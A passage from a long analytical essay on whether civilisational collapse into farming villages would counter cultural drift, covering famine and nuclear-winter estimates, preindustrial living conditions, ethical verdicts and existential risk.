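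But the same scarcity would leave fewer people free to do research, and a slow rise would give rulers plenty of time to merge the villages first. The next civilisation would also have to rebuild much of what a serious attempt to deal with drift needs, such as population statistics and records of how hundreds of societies lived. It would have to reinvent the theory of cultural evolution, unless the right books survived and somebody took them seriously.

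This civilisation has all of those things now, along with a tradition of open inquiry, which Hanson thinks might not return. It has hardly begun to work on drift, so its chance of success could still rise a good deal, whereas nobody alive can do much to improve the judgement of people who may live in a thousand years. Slower growth would favour the next attempt, but that advantage seems too small to make up for what the attempt would lack.

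## Deaths and living conditions

The comparison between this attempt and the next leaves out the people who would die in between. The number of deaths would depend mainly on how many people farming villages could feed worldwide and how quickly the population had to fall to that level.

### How many people villages could feed

About 600 million people were alive in 1700, compared with about 8.3 billion now. A village world could feed more people than lived in 1700, mostly because farmers have cleared so much land since. Historians estimate that there was 300 to 400 million hectares of cropland in 1700, and there is about 1.6 billion today. If each hectare fed as many people as it did then, today's cropland would feed roughly 2.4 to 3.2 billion. Potatoes and maize, which much of the Old World hardly grew in 1700, would raise that figure, but some of the newer land is poor or needs pumped water,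 which would lower it.

Another estimate starts with today's population and subtracts the people who depend on modern farming inputs. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser from air and natural gas, and in 2008 Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated that it fed 48 percent of the world's population. The share is probably similar now, so losing this fertiliser alone would leave food for a little over four billion people. Villagers would also lose tractors, pesticides and electric pumps.

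Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how much yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans would fall without industrial inputs. They used maps of yields, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery and climate to fit a statistical model that predicts yields, then ran it without the industrial inputs. In the first year, while farmers could still ration leftover stocks, yields would fall by 15 to 37 percent, depending on the crop. Once the stocks had gone, the loss would be 35 percent for rice, 42 percent for soybeans and 48 percent for wheat and maize. African farmers would lose only about a quarter of their yields, since many of them already use few industrial inputs, while parts of Central Europe would lose up to three-quarters.

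The true loss would probably be larger. Moersdorf and colleagues had no usable data on seed supply or crop varieties, and many modern varieties do well only with plenty of fertiliser. Most maize in rich countries is hybrid, and replanted hybrid seed gives a poorer, less even crop. An earlier estimate, based on preindustrial yields, put the loss at 60 percent.

A rough formula turns these losses into a population:

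people fed = 8.3 billion × 1.16 × share of yields left × share of that food people could still use.

The 1.16 comes from *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024), which calculates that the world's present food supply meets about 116 percent of what people need. Working animals would need feed, but they would mostly replace the pigs, chickens and cattle that now eat about a third of the world's crop calories. The last share allows for grain that rots or can't reach a hungry district, and for the extra food people need when they do heavy work. Nobody has measured this share, but a half to three-quarters seems a reasonable guess. Villages could feed about 4 billion people if yields fell to 55 percent of today's level and three-quarters of the food were usable, or 1.9 billion if yields fell to 40 percent and half were usable.

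So a village world could probably feed about three billion people, give or take a billion. In 1900 farmers fed 1.6 billion people on a little over half of today's cropland with almost no synthetic fertiliser, which also suggests about three billion for all of today's cropland. But those farmers had railways and steamships to move the grain, which a village world would lack.

### Sudden deaths and missing births

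If the population suddenly had to fall from 8.3 billion to between two and four billion, roughly 4.3 to 6.3 billion people would die.

The toll would probably be higher, because these figures describe established villages. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules at the peak around 1918, but now has fewer than seven million, and hardly any can pull a plough. Breeding and training more would take decades, and starving people tend to eat their animals and seed grain. The population could easily fall well below what the land would later support. Some people with enough food would also die for lack of medicine. For example, about nine million people have type 1 diabetes, and most would die within weeks or months without insulin.

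In a slow decline, nobody would have to starve. In the earlier example, where women have 1.5 children on average after the population peaks at ten billion, the population would take a little over a century to fall to three billion. About eight billion fewer people would be born in that time than if the population had stayed at ten billion. Whether that is a loss depends on how one values future generations, but it is clearly different from eight billion people dying early.

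The speed of the fall therefore matters more than the final population. If industry broke down only in 2250, as in the earlier example, villages could in principle feed nearly all of the roughly three billion people alive then. Many would still die because they would live in the wrong places without tools or farming skills, but the toll might be in the hundreds of millions instead of the billions.

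### What models of nuclear famine add

Researchers have studied in detail the famine that might follow a nuclear war, one example of a sudden worldwide loss of food. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and it would block sunlight for years. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) summarises the main estimates, which Xia, Robock and other colleagues published in 2022.

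The 2022 team started with six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes. They used a climate model to estimate the temperature, rainfall and sunlight for each, then put the results into models of crops and fisheries. From these they worked out how much food each country would have in the second year after the war, assuming that people had eaten all stored food by then and that countries had stopped trading food.

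With 5 million tonnes of soot, crop calories fell by 7 percent over the first five years. With 47 million tonnes, which might follow a war between India and Pakistan, they fell by up to half. With 150 million tonnes, the amount modelled for a war between the United States and Russia, they fell by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. To estimate deaths, the team assumed that each country gave as many people as possible a minimum ration and gave the rest nothing. By the end of the second year, 255 million people would have no food in the smallest case and 5.3 billion in the largest, out of 6.7 billion in the countries studied. The explosions themselves would kill about 360 million in the largest case. Robock and colleagues now put famine deaths in that case at about six billion.

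They also say that the models leave out damage to transport, fertiliser supplies, seeds and social order, so the real famine could be worse. On the other hand, the 2022 team modelled only simple adaptations, such as eating grain meant for livestock. Rivers and colleagues studied the same scenario of 150 million tonnes of soot and estimated how much a better response could achieve. The table gives the share of the world's minimum calorie needs that people could meet in the worst month.

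| Response | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, and animal feed and biofuel crops redirected to people | 29% | 52% |
| The same, with stores rationed over several years and people fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
| The same, with new foods such as seaweed, greenhouse crops and protein made from natural gas | 68% | 109% |

With neither trade nor any of these measures, the figure was 15 percent. Famine after a nuclear war therefore looks much less certain than it did from the 2022 figures, provided governments and markets still work. But trade might be badly disrupted. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled the effects of 37 million tonnes of soot and found that most countries would lose between half and all of their food imports.

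A collapse into villages would rule out most of the improvement, because villages would by definition have no long-distance trade and nobody could run a factory that makes protein from gas. Villagers could still ration grain and plant hardier crops. But Rivers and colleagues treat even their figures for a world without trade as an upper limit on how many people would survive, because the figures leave out conflict and economic breakdown.

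More recent crop modelling makes the worst case slightly less severe. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi, Montes and colleagues, 2025) modelled farmers switching to faster-maturing maize as the weather cooled. The harvest still fell by 80 percent with 150 million tonnes of soot, and recovery took 7 to 12 years across the scenarios.

The amount of soot is much less certain than its effects. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025) reports relatively large uncertainties about the fires and their smoke, and about how people would respond. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory has argued that far less soot would reach the stratosphere, and *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided.

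If the high soot figures are right, this route would be a poor way to reach village life, because the small farmers best able to carry on without industry would starve along with everyone else. In the largest case in the 2022 model, India would lose about two-thirds of its food, even though it is far from the worst of the cold.

### Life in a farming village

Before modern medicine, about 27 percent of babies died in their first year and 46 percent of children died before adulthood, according to averages that Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson calculated in 2013 using figures from many past societies. Worldwide, about 4 percent of children now die before adulthood.

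Childhood deaths were the main reason life expectancy was so low. People who reached twenty often lived into their fifties or sixties. Life expectancy was mostly in the thirties in England between 1550 and 1800, and below thirty in France in the mid-eighteenth century. The world average is now about 73.

Survivors of a collapse would do somewhat better than this if they remembered what causes disease. In Sweden, about one baby in five died in its first year around 1750, but one in ten by 1900, decades before antibiotics. Smallpox no longer exists, and clean water with a little salt and sugar can save many children with severe diarrhoea. If villagers kept using this knowledge, perhaps a quarter of their children would die instead of nearly half, though this is only a guess. A quarter would still be about six times the present rate.

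Isolation would reduce some diseases. Measles needs a connected population of several hundred thousand to keep circulating, so it would die out in most places. But people who have never been exposed to a disease have no immunity to it. Measles returned to the Faroe Islands in 1846 after an absence of 65 years, and about 6,000 of the 7,800 islanders caught it within months.

Hunger would come back with every run of bad harvests. The French famine of 1693–94 killed about 1.3 million people, or about 6 percent of the population. In Finland, where importing grain was much harder, between a quarter and a third of the people died in 1696–97. The death rate in a village without roads or trading partners would be closer to Finland's.

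Most people would spend their lives producing food and cloth. An American farmer in 1830 needed 250 to 300 hours to produce a hundred bushels of wheat, enough to feed about ten people for a year. By the 1980s it took about three hours. Before spinning machines, several spinners were needed to supply one weaver with thread, and nearly all the spinners were women.

In early modern England, the mother died in roughly one birth in a hundred, so a woman who had six children ran about a 6 percent risk of dying in childbirth. The worldwide rate is now about one in five hundred. Farming methods can also affect women's position for a very long time. In 2013 Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found that people whose ancestors farmed with ploughs, which favour male strength, still hold less equal views about women's work. A village world might well develop new norms on marriage and authority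 that most women alive now would hate.

Violence is harder to predict because it depends on what replaces the state. Late medieval Europe had perhaps 20 to 40 murders a year per 100,000 people, compared with about one in western Europe today. Some stateless societies, such as the Mae Enga of New Guinea, have been far more violent, and others have been fairly peaceful.

Many villagers in the past were not free. Russia had about 23 million privately owned serfs in 1857, more than a third of its population. A collapse would destroy the states that now forbid such arrangements, as well as the kind of state that once enforced them.

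### Whether collapse sets people free

Some historians think states caused hardships that are blamed here on village life. The anthropologist and political scientist James C. Scott argued this in *Against the Grain* (2017). Early states taxed grain, conscripted labour and captured slaves, and their crowded towns bred disease. When a state fell, Scott argued, many of its people moved away and lived by a mix of farming, herding and foraging. Archaeologists call the abandonment of a palace a collapse, even though the people who used to supply its food may have eaten better afterwards.

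Kemp agrees that most accounts of collapse come from the people who had the most to lose. After Egypt's Old Kingdom fell, a provincial governor called Ankhtifi claimed in his tomb inscription that people were so hungry they ate their children. Archaeologists have found signs of a drought but little evidence of mass starvation, and ordinary people's tombs became richer and more common. A later Egyptian poem laments that servants speak freely and that a man who once had nowhere to sleep now owns a bed. Kemp also estimates that the Roman Empire enslaved 100 to 200 million people over its history, so a great many people had reason to want it to end.

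His modern example is Somalia, whose government fell in 1991. Ten years later, deaths of mothers in childbirth had fallen by 30 percent, infant deaths by 24 percent and extreme poverty by almost 20 percent. Schooling and adult literacy had got worse, but on most measures Somalis had also gained on their neighbours in Kenya, Djibouti and Ethiopia.

Comparing Somalia with its neighbours answers the objection that life was improving everywhere, but it can't show what a worldwide collapse would do. The industrial world kept functioning after Somalia lost its state, so Somalis could still import food and medicine and receive money from relatives abroad. Even so, a famine in the early 1990s killed at least 200,000 people.

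Skeletons provide some of the best evidence that ordinary people gained from the fall of Rome. Willem Jongman and colleagues reported in 2019 that people in the empire became shorter as its population grew, and taller again as the population fell. Early medieval men excavated in central Italy were roughly two centimetres taller than Roman men. If height reflects childhood health, the collapse seems to have made children healthier.

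It is less clear that lower taxes were the reason. Jongman and colleagues found that people got shorter even as their diets improved, and attributed the decline in height to diseases that spread through crowded towns and along trade routes. Wealthy Romans also often cremated their dead, so the Roman sample is missing some of the best-fed people. Skeletons of people who grew up after a collapse can't show how many died during it.

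The historian Bret Devereaux thinks that Roman rule probably left ordinary people better off. He argues in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* that a family with a tiled roof, decent pottery and clean water from an aqueduct is better off than one that eats the same grain in a mud hut. Post-Roman villagers may have grown taller while losing many of these comforts, so both sides of the debate could be partly right.

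The evidence from wages is stronger. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people around 1350, and landlords then had to compete for workers. English lawmakers tried to hold pay down, but farm labourers' real wages roughly doubled over the next century. Harvest workers also ate much more meat than before. Sharon DeWitte compared skeletons from London cemeteries and found that people tended to live longer after the plague than before it.

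But survivors did not gain everywhere. In much of eastern Europe, landowners responded to a shortage of workers over the following centuries by tying peasants to the land. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that one should expect this when land is plentiful, because free peasants can then leave and farm for themselves, and a landowner can live off their work only by stopping them from leaving. Whether peasants end up with higher wages or in serfdom then depends on who has the weapons. A collapse into villages would leave plenty of land per survivor, giving the strong the same reason to hold workers by force.

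The Black Death also differed from a modern collapse in that it killed people but spared fields, ploughs, mills and oxen, so half as many workers could farm the best of the same land with the same methods. A modern collapse would cut yields by roughly half. The population would have to fall by about as much before the survivors had as much food each as people have today, and they would have to work far harder to get it. Even in the fourteenth century, the extra meat that the survivors' grandchildren ate did not make up for the harm to people alive in 1347, who faced at least a one-in-three chance of a horrible death.

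Kemp writes that "the future of collapse looks far grimmer than the past". The average European now uses about 230,000 calories of energy a day, counting heating, electricity and construction as well as food, compared with about 4,000 for an ice-age forager. People who depend on that much energy can't leave a failing state and live by foraging. States that collapse today may also use nuclear weapons in the process.

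The strongest version of Scott's argument still holds. If a collapse had already happened, and the survivors kept modern hygiene and kept out new overlords, they might live much better than serfs did in 1700. But most people alive today are not serfs. They would lose a life expectancy of 73 years, and most would die before they could live in such a village.

### When hardship does the selecting

Someone who accepts Hanson's theory might answer that the hardship is useful, because poverty and early death cause much of the selection. If so, villagers could not get the benefits of that selection without much of the suffering.

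The suffering would be enormous. With three billion people and a life expectancy of thirty, about 100 million babies would be born each year, and at the historical rate of child mortality, about 46 million children would die each year. Today about six million children die each year, in a population nearly three times as large. One helpful norm would need 500 years or more to spread, and at least 23 billion children would die in that time. Better hygiene might halve that number.

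Nearly all of those deaths would do nothing to improve norms, because only deaths that result from a bad custom help selection to remove it. Dysentery kills children in villages with good and bad marriage customs alike, and a hailstorm can ruin any village's crops.

The hardship would also vary over time. After a sudden collapse, the survivors would have more land than they could farm. Devereaux points out that preindustrial populations grew slowly, so a society with spare resources could keep them for centuries. If one billion people survived and their numbers grew by half a percent a year, it would take about 220 years to reach three billion. Village life would be at its best in those years, when villages could also most easily survive bad customs. Kings might already have returned by the time land was scarce enough for mistakes to cause serious hardship.

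Sensible villagers would try to escape the hardship by boiling their water, storing grain and agreeing to feed one another after a bad harvest. These measures would save lives, but the agreements would also keep badly run villages going, and selection works only if those villages fail.

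## What would be lost in the long run

The famine after a sudden collapse would end within a few years, but the change in how people live could last for thousands of years. Whether that change would be an existential catastrophe depends on what someone thinks makes a future valuable and whose lives they count.

Baum and colleagues survey the main disagreements. Some people would add up the quality of life of everyone who will ever live. Others look at the average, or at the people who are worst off. Some want humanity to survive and flourish but don't mind how many people there are. People also disagree about whether nature matters for its own sake, whether suffering should count for more than happiness, and whether a life in the year 5000 counts as much as one today.

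### What Hanson wants to keep

Hanson doesn't regard the slow decline he predicts as an existential catastrophe. In the Manifest talk quoted in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he called it "not that terrible" and then "pretty bad". He expected a "loss of liberality" and thought successors would throw away much of what people now create and collect. He minds the loss of open inquiry most.

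Hanson's theory that rich societies return to the ways of foragers implies some further losses. *Our Big Oops* lists more democracy, travel and leisure, and less war and dominance, among the results of that return. Harsher selection would presumably reverse these changes. Hanson says that most people in the farming era lived under elites who didn't care about the general welfare and couldn't be persuaded by argument. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Ivan adds the loss of liberal norms about sex and gender, which women in particular would have reason to miss.

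Art forms that suit village life, such as song and carving, would survive, but most films and recordings now exist only as digital files, which would be lost once the machines that read them stopped working. Exploration would mostly stop, since no village could pay for a space telescope or an Antarctic station.

### The last one percent

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

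His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If one percent survive, nearly all of human history may still be to come. He thought this should persuade both people who care about the total amount of happiness and people who care more about science, the arts and moral progress, since extinction would end all three.

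Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess in 2019. Only about a quarter of the people they asked thought the last one percent made the bigger difference. The share rose to about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three-quarters when they told people that humanity would otherwise have an extremely long and good future. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what people expect the future to be like.

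A village collapse would kill perhaps half to three-quarters of humanity, a smaller share than in Parfit's second outcome. If the survivors' descendants rebuilt, Parfit's argument implies that the collapse would be a terrible disaster but far less bad than extinction. However, the argument assumes that the survivors have a great future ahead of them. If their descendants stayed in villages until the species died out, science would end and far fewer people would ever live, so much of what Parfit thought made extinction so bad would still be lost.

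In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes, one of which covers this case. The classes differ in whether and how humanity reaches "technological maturity", roughly the point at which people can do nearly everything that technology could ever allow. Humanity could go extinct before reaching it, survive but never reach it (which Bostrom called permanent stagnation), reach it in a way that is badly and irreversibly flawed, or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them.

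Bostrom divided permanent stagnation into three kinds, all of which appear in the debate about drift. A village collapse from which people never rebuilt would be an "unrecovered collapse". If innovation stopped for good but industry survived, as in Jones's model of a shrinking population, that would be "plateauing". The third kind, "recurrent collapse", is an endless cycle of falls and recoveries. Hanson describes such a cycle in *Nature, Culture, Or Law?*, though it would end if some civilisation found a better fix for drift. Waiting for collapses to correct culture would therefore be an existential catastrophe itself if nothing ever ended the cycle.

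A collapse followed by one lasting recovery belongs to none of these classes if the new civilisation turns out about as well as this one would have. If the new civilisation still had slavery or a compulsory religion when it reached technological maturity, and never gave it up, the collapse would belong to the third class.

### A sum for three futures

A rough calculation shows how much depends on recovery. Total welfare is the number of people alive at a time, multiplied by how many years humanity lasts and by average welfare. A year of life at today's average welfare counts as 1, and a year that is neither good nor bad for the person living it counts as 0. The assumptions are that a year in a farming village counts as 0.3, that villages hold three billion people and an industrial world eight billion, and that humanity lasts another million years, about as long as a typical mammal species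 survives.

| Future | People × years × welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent villages | 3 billion × 1,000,000 × 0.3 | 900 trillion |
| Villages for 1,000 years, then recovery | (3 billion × 1,000 × 0.3) + (8 billion × 999,000 × 1) | 7,993 trillion |
| No collapse | 8 billion × 1,000,000 × 1 | 8,000 trillion |

On these numbers, if humanity stayed in villages permanently, it would lose 89 percent of the total. That is much closer to extinction, which would lose all of it, than to a future without a collapse. A thousand years of village life followed by full recovery would lose less than 0.1 percent.

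The chance of recovery therefore matters far more than how long recovery takes. If that chance is 95 percent, the expected loss is about 4.5 percent of the total, nearly all of it from the 5 percent chance that people never rebuild. If the chance of recovery is 50 percent, the expected loss is about 44 percent.

The result also depends on how long each kind of society would last. If everything ended in 2,000 years anyway, a thousand-year delay would lose 44 percent of the total instead of almost nothing. If villages could last a million years but an industrial civilisation would destroy itself within about 110,000 years, permanent villages would have the higher total. Nobody knows how long either would last. If people eventually settled other planets, the total without a collapse could be vastly larger, and failing to recover would be that much worse.

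A villager's welfare may be the least certain number. If it were 0.8 instead of 0.3, permanent villages would keep 30 percent of the total. If village life were so bad that most people would have been better off never living it, the figure would be negative and permanent villages would be worse than extinction. Few people who have lived in farming villages seem to have thought their lives were that bad, but this evidence leaves out the nearly half who died as children.

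The calculation also has the disturbing implication that a collapse with a 95 percent chance of recovery would raise the expected total if it made later civilisations only about 5 percent better for the rest of time. The deaths would hardly affect the result. If five billion people each lost forty years of life, the loss would be 0.2 trillion years, or one part in 40,000 of the total.

This is a weak argument for a collapse, because nobody could know that it would improve the next million years by 5 percent. It might as easily make them 5 percent worse, and the earlier comparison between this attempt and the next gave little reason to expect an improvement. The result is also a good reason not to judge right and wrong by the sum alone. Most people think it is wrong to kill billions even for a large gain to others, and many philosophers who care a great deal about the distant future agree.

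Baum and colleagues use a similar view, which counts everyone's welfare equally no matter when they live, to show why preventing a permanent loss of advanced civilisation might deserve priority. They use it only as an illustration, and some of them reject it. They also complain that earlier writers on the subject seldom studied carefully what would happen after a catastrophe, and without such study it is hard to say whether extinction or lasting collapse deserves more attention.

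### Verdicts from other ethical views

Some philosophers think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for some particular person. The timing of a conception determines who is born, so within a few generations a collapse would lead to entirely different people. A woman born in a village in 2400 would never have existed without the collapse. On this view, permanent villages would be no loss to her or to anyone else born after the collapse, as long as their lives were worth living.

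On this view, a collapse would be bad only because it would harm the people alive when it happens, several billion of whom would die. That is a very strong reason to avoid one, and the chance of recovery barely affects it. The view also removes most of the supposed benefit, because the people who would enjoy a better-adapted culture a thousand years later would not have been worse off without the collapse. A slow decline would harm few people by this standard, although someone who has spent her life on a scientific project might reasonably feel harmed if nobody would ever continue it.

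Hunger and the deaths of children would be common again in a village world, but factory farming would end, because villagers would lack the imported feed and reliable power it needs. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion farm animals in 2012, and a substantial fraction of these had suffered on factory farms. They think it plausible that this suffering outweighs everything good in the world. If animals count for nearly as much as people, a village world might contain less suffering than the present one.

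The same reasoning may imply that extinction would be better still. It also assumes that factory farming would otherwise continue, but meat grown from cells might eventually replace it. A collapse would end research on such meat, and a recovery would probably bring factory farms back along with industry. Someone who wants to reduce animal suffering over the long run therefore has good reason to prefer changing how the present civilisation treats animals.

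The answer is simpler if we judge by average welfare. Village life would be much worse than life today for the average person, and the smaller population wouldn't change that judgment. People who give priority to the worst off would reach much the same verdict. Many of the world's poorest people already farm by hand, but they would lose vaccines, food aid and any chance of a better-paid job.

People who value culture might disagree about permanent villages, which would end most science and leave no orchestras. Someone who values variety more than scale might still prefer thousands of village traditions to one global elite culture. Ivan is partly drawn to this view and ends his essay hoping to "weave true deep cultural diversity back into the world", though he wants to do this through innovation. *The People's History of Collapse* warns against judging a civilisation by its finest products.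 People remember Rome for its monuments and art, which represent the lives of a small minority, and forget the war, poverty and slavery that most of its subjects experienced.

### Modernity as the greater harm

Murphy, an astrophysicist who writes about the limits of growth, would hardly consider the end of modern civilisation a loss. He says of the development that led to it, including the alphabet, "I wish the whole tragedy had never happened". He thinks people belong in a community of living things, and that farming took them out of it by letting them decide which plants and animals may live. Stored food then supported armies, hierarchy and accounting, which led to writing and money.

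Murphy doesn't think fossil fuels or capitalism were the original mistake. The British navy ran out of good domestic timber while its ships still sailed by wind, and began to fetch wood from around the world. Farming also sped up population growth. Murphy calculates that ten million people, doubling every 2,000 years, would reach ten billion in about 20,000 years. That is very fast in evolutionary terms, so he thinks even slow growth under farming would eventually have overwhelmed other species.

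Permanent farming villages would therefore not satisfy Murphy. He supports small-scale farming as a transition while the population shrinks, and recognises that people will go on growing food for many generations. But he doubts that farming can last, since ten thousand years is too short a test. He has more confidence in a much smaller population living mostly by foraging, because people have used fire for at least a million and a half years. Chris Smaje, a farmer and writer whose views Murphy discusses, is less hostile to farming and points out that many local farming societies lasted for generations without becoming expansionist states.

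Listing what people would lose can't refute Murphy's values, because he thinks other species have claims too. Such a list leaves out the habitats that industrial society has destroyed on an enormous scale. His view of foragers is easier to dispute. Most of the large animals of Australia and the Americas died out after foragers arrived, and many researchers think hunting was at least partly to blame.

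A village collapse might also do less for wildlife than Murphy's argument suggests. With yields roughly halved, three billion villagers could need most of the land farmed now, and they would cut wood for all their heating and cooking. Hungry survivors would hunt whatever they could catch. Wildlife would gain from the end of industrial fishing and most pollution, but it probably wouldn't recover on a large scale until there were far fewer farmers.

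### Adaptive does not mean good

Hanson's argument is about which cultures last, and a culture can last without being good. *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* lists 32 modern trends that Hanson collected so that his followers could judge which ones were maladaptive and how easily people could reverse them. They include the abolition of slavery, less discrimination against women, more democracy and freer speech. Hanson does not propose bringing slavery back. But if somebody proved that abolition had made societies less likely to last, almost nobody would conclude that it had been a mistake.

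Hanson answers in *Our Big Oops* that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through their descendants or successors needs those people to exist, which makes being adaptive a means to other ends. This is a good answer for someone whose aims reach far into the future, but it has much less force for someone who simply wants to live decently now.

It also leaves open how much to give up in order to last. Suppose a culture has a 20 percent chance of surviving with everything its members value intact, and a 60 percent chance if it drops two-thirds of what they value. The expected amount that survives is the same in both cases, because 20 percent of the whole equals 60 percent of a third. If the culture had to give up more than two-thirds for the same 60 percent chance, its members would be worse off by their own standards, even though their culture would be three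 times as likely to last.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the rise of farming, which was highly adaptive but probably made most people's lives worse for thousands of years. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, but they got more food from the same land, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. Foragers therefore had to move, die or start farming.

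Assadi thinks a world government, strong cooperation between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent an evolutionary future. A village collapse would rule out the first two for a long time. Mountains and forests might protect some communities, but only by weakening selection, as in New Guinea. A village world in which selection worked well would be a nearly pure case of an evolutionary future.

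Competition might even change what people want, so that when they could finally choose their future, they would choose something their ancestors would have hated. Assadi thinks such "value erosion" could plausibly be an existential catastrophe, but he leaves open how bad a future nobody chose would be and thinks that trying to prevent one could create other dangers. If he is right, a collapse could do lasting harm by restarting selection.

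### Whether the argument is circular

Ivan suspects the argument is circular. The present culture will die because it is badly adapted. People want to save its most precious parts from natural selection, but the wish to resist selection is what made the culture badly adapted.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a related objection. Hanson asks people to look at their culture from outside, yet everything he fears losing is something its members value. He answered that people who take the outside view can see that their culture is under threat, and the reply was that caring about the threat still means judging from inside. Hanson makes the problem worse in *Culture As A Cruel Master*, where he says that people copy both their goals and their methods from prestigious associates. A reader asked why, in that case, anyone should assume that the values they happen to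 hold now are better than later ones.

The best answer is that nobody has to assume this. A person can know that her love of open inquiry came from her upbringing and still want open inquiry to continue, just as she can know that she would have had different children with another husband and still love the ones she has. Hanson can use the outside view to forecast which cultures will last, while people's reasons to care about the forecast come from values they already hold. His argument then isn't circular, but it will persuade only people who share enough of those values, since a devout Amish farmer might accept every step and look forward to the result.

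Ivan's puzzle is about a trade-off. Resisting selection on every norm at once may well be fatal to a culture, but resisting it on a few is not necessarily fatal, so the difficulty is deciding which few. Hanson points out that a government that pursued today's values and updated them every few years would drift along with the culture. A government that pursued a fixed measure, such as population or total output, would probably avoid drift but sacrifice many other things people care about. Somebody would have to write down what matters in a form that later generations would still accept, and Hanson finds it very hard to see what that could be.

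In *Macro Cultural Debt*, he advises packaging the precious parts of present culture with others that make the whole adaptive. By "macro cultural debt" he means the harm a society will eventually suffer from letting key parts of its culture decay. He thinks this debt has built up mostly in areas such as friendship, parenting and art, where people choose by feeling and self-expression, and much less in business, where firms compete on measurable results. A society that wants to keep a few things from the areas with the most debt would have to let most of the rest adapt.

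Something like this has happened before. Christian monks copied pagan Latin poets partly because they needed good Latin for religious work. The poems survived inside a religion that was spreading for other reasons.

How long a prized practice could be passed on in this way depends on how much of a burden it is to the group that keeps it. Suppose groups that drop the practice grow 1 percent more in each generation. After a thousand years, or 40 generations, their numbers would have risen about 1.5-fold relative to the groups that kept it. With a 5 percent advantage, they would have risen sevenfold. A practice that was only a slight burden could therefore last a long time even if it did nothing for survival, but a more burdensome one would need to be useful, or so sacred that people refused to drop it.

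A rich country can support open inquiry by thousands of scholars without anyone going hungry. In a village of a thousand people, even a few adults who read instead of farming would be a noticeable burden in a bad year.

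## Whether villages would be safer from other catastrophes

A village that could barely support a scholar could not run a weapons laboratory. A world of such villages might appeal to someone who fears human extinction but cares little about drift, because the most feared causes of extinction all depend on industry.

### Dangers that need industry

While a village world lasted, nobody could build a nuclear weapon, engineer a pathogen or train an advanced AI system. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) review the main possible causes of extinction and judge natural ones extremely unlikely. They think the greatest danger plausibly comes from technologies that nobody has developed yet.

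Estimates of the danger vary widely, and most are several years old. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. That total included a one in ten chance from AI not aligned with human values and a one in thirty chance from engineered pandemics. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins regard these figures as partly guesswork, and the philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the pandemic figure is too high. Specialists in a 2008 survey put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19 percent, but that survey is now mostly of historical interest.

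In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, have been less worried. In a 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1 percent, compared with 6 percent among specialists. But the superforecasters also gave AI only about a 2 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. All these estimates predate today's far more capable AI systems.

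### Why giving up technology might not work

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the fullest argument that technology itself could be the problem. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there could be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

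Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing terrible things, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives are so diverse that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as killing 15 percent of the world's people, or more than halving world output for over a decade.

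The danger could take several forms. A discovery might let a small group destroy a city with common materials, or a new weapon might give a decisive advantage to whichever state attacked first. Billions of people might each gain a little from an activity that would wreck the climate if everyone did it. An experiment might go disastrously wrong even if the scientists were careful.

A village world would be safe from nearly all of this for as long as it stayed poor. But Bostrom says giving up technology in general looks "exceedingly unpromising" as a solution. People almost everywhere would have to stop inventing things, which he considers hardly realistic, and if they did stop, the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. A collapse would remove the need to persuade everyone, but permanent stagnation would still be an existential catastrophe. The collapse would also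 kill half to three-quarters of humanity, which far exceeds his threshold for the devastation it was supposed to prevent.

A temporary collapse also wouldn't remove the danger for good. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery. In the worst version, societies break up and fight until nobody can put a bomb together even from scrap, and the destruction stops. But the survivors remember the discovery and pass it on, so the danger returns as soon as people can make sheet glass and electric generators again. Even if everyone forgot the discovery, later physicists would make it again.

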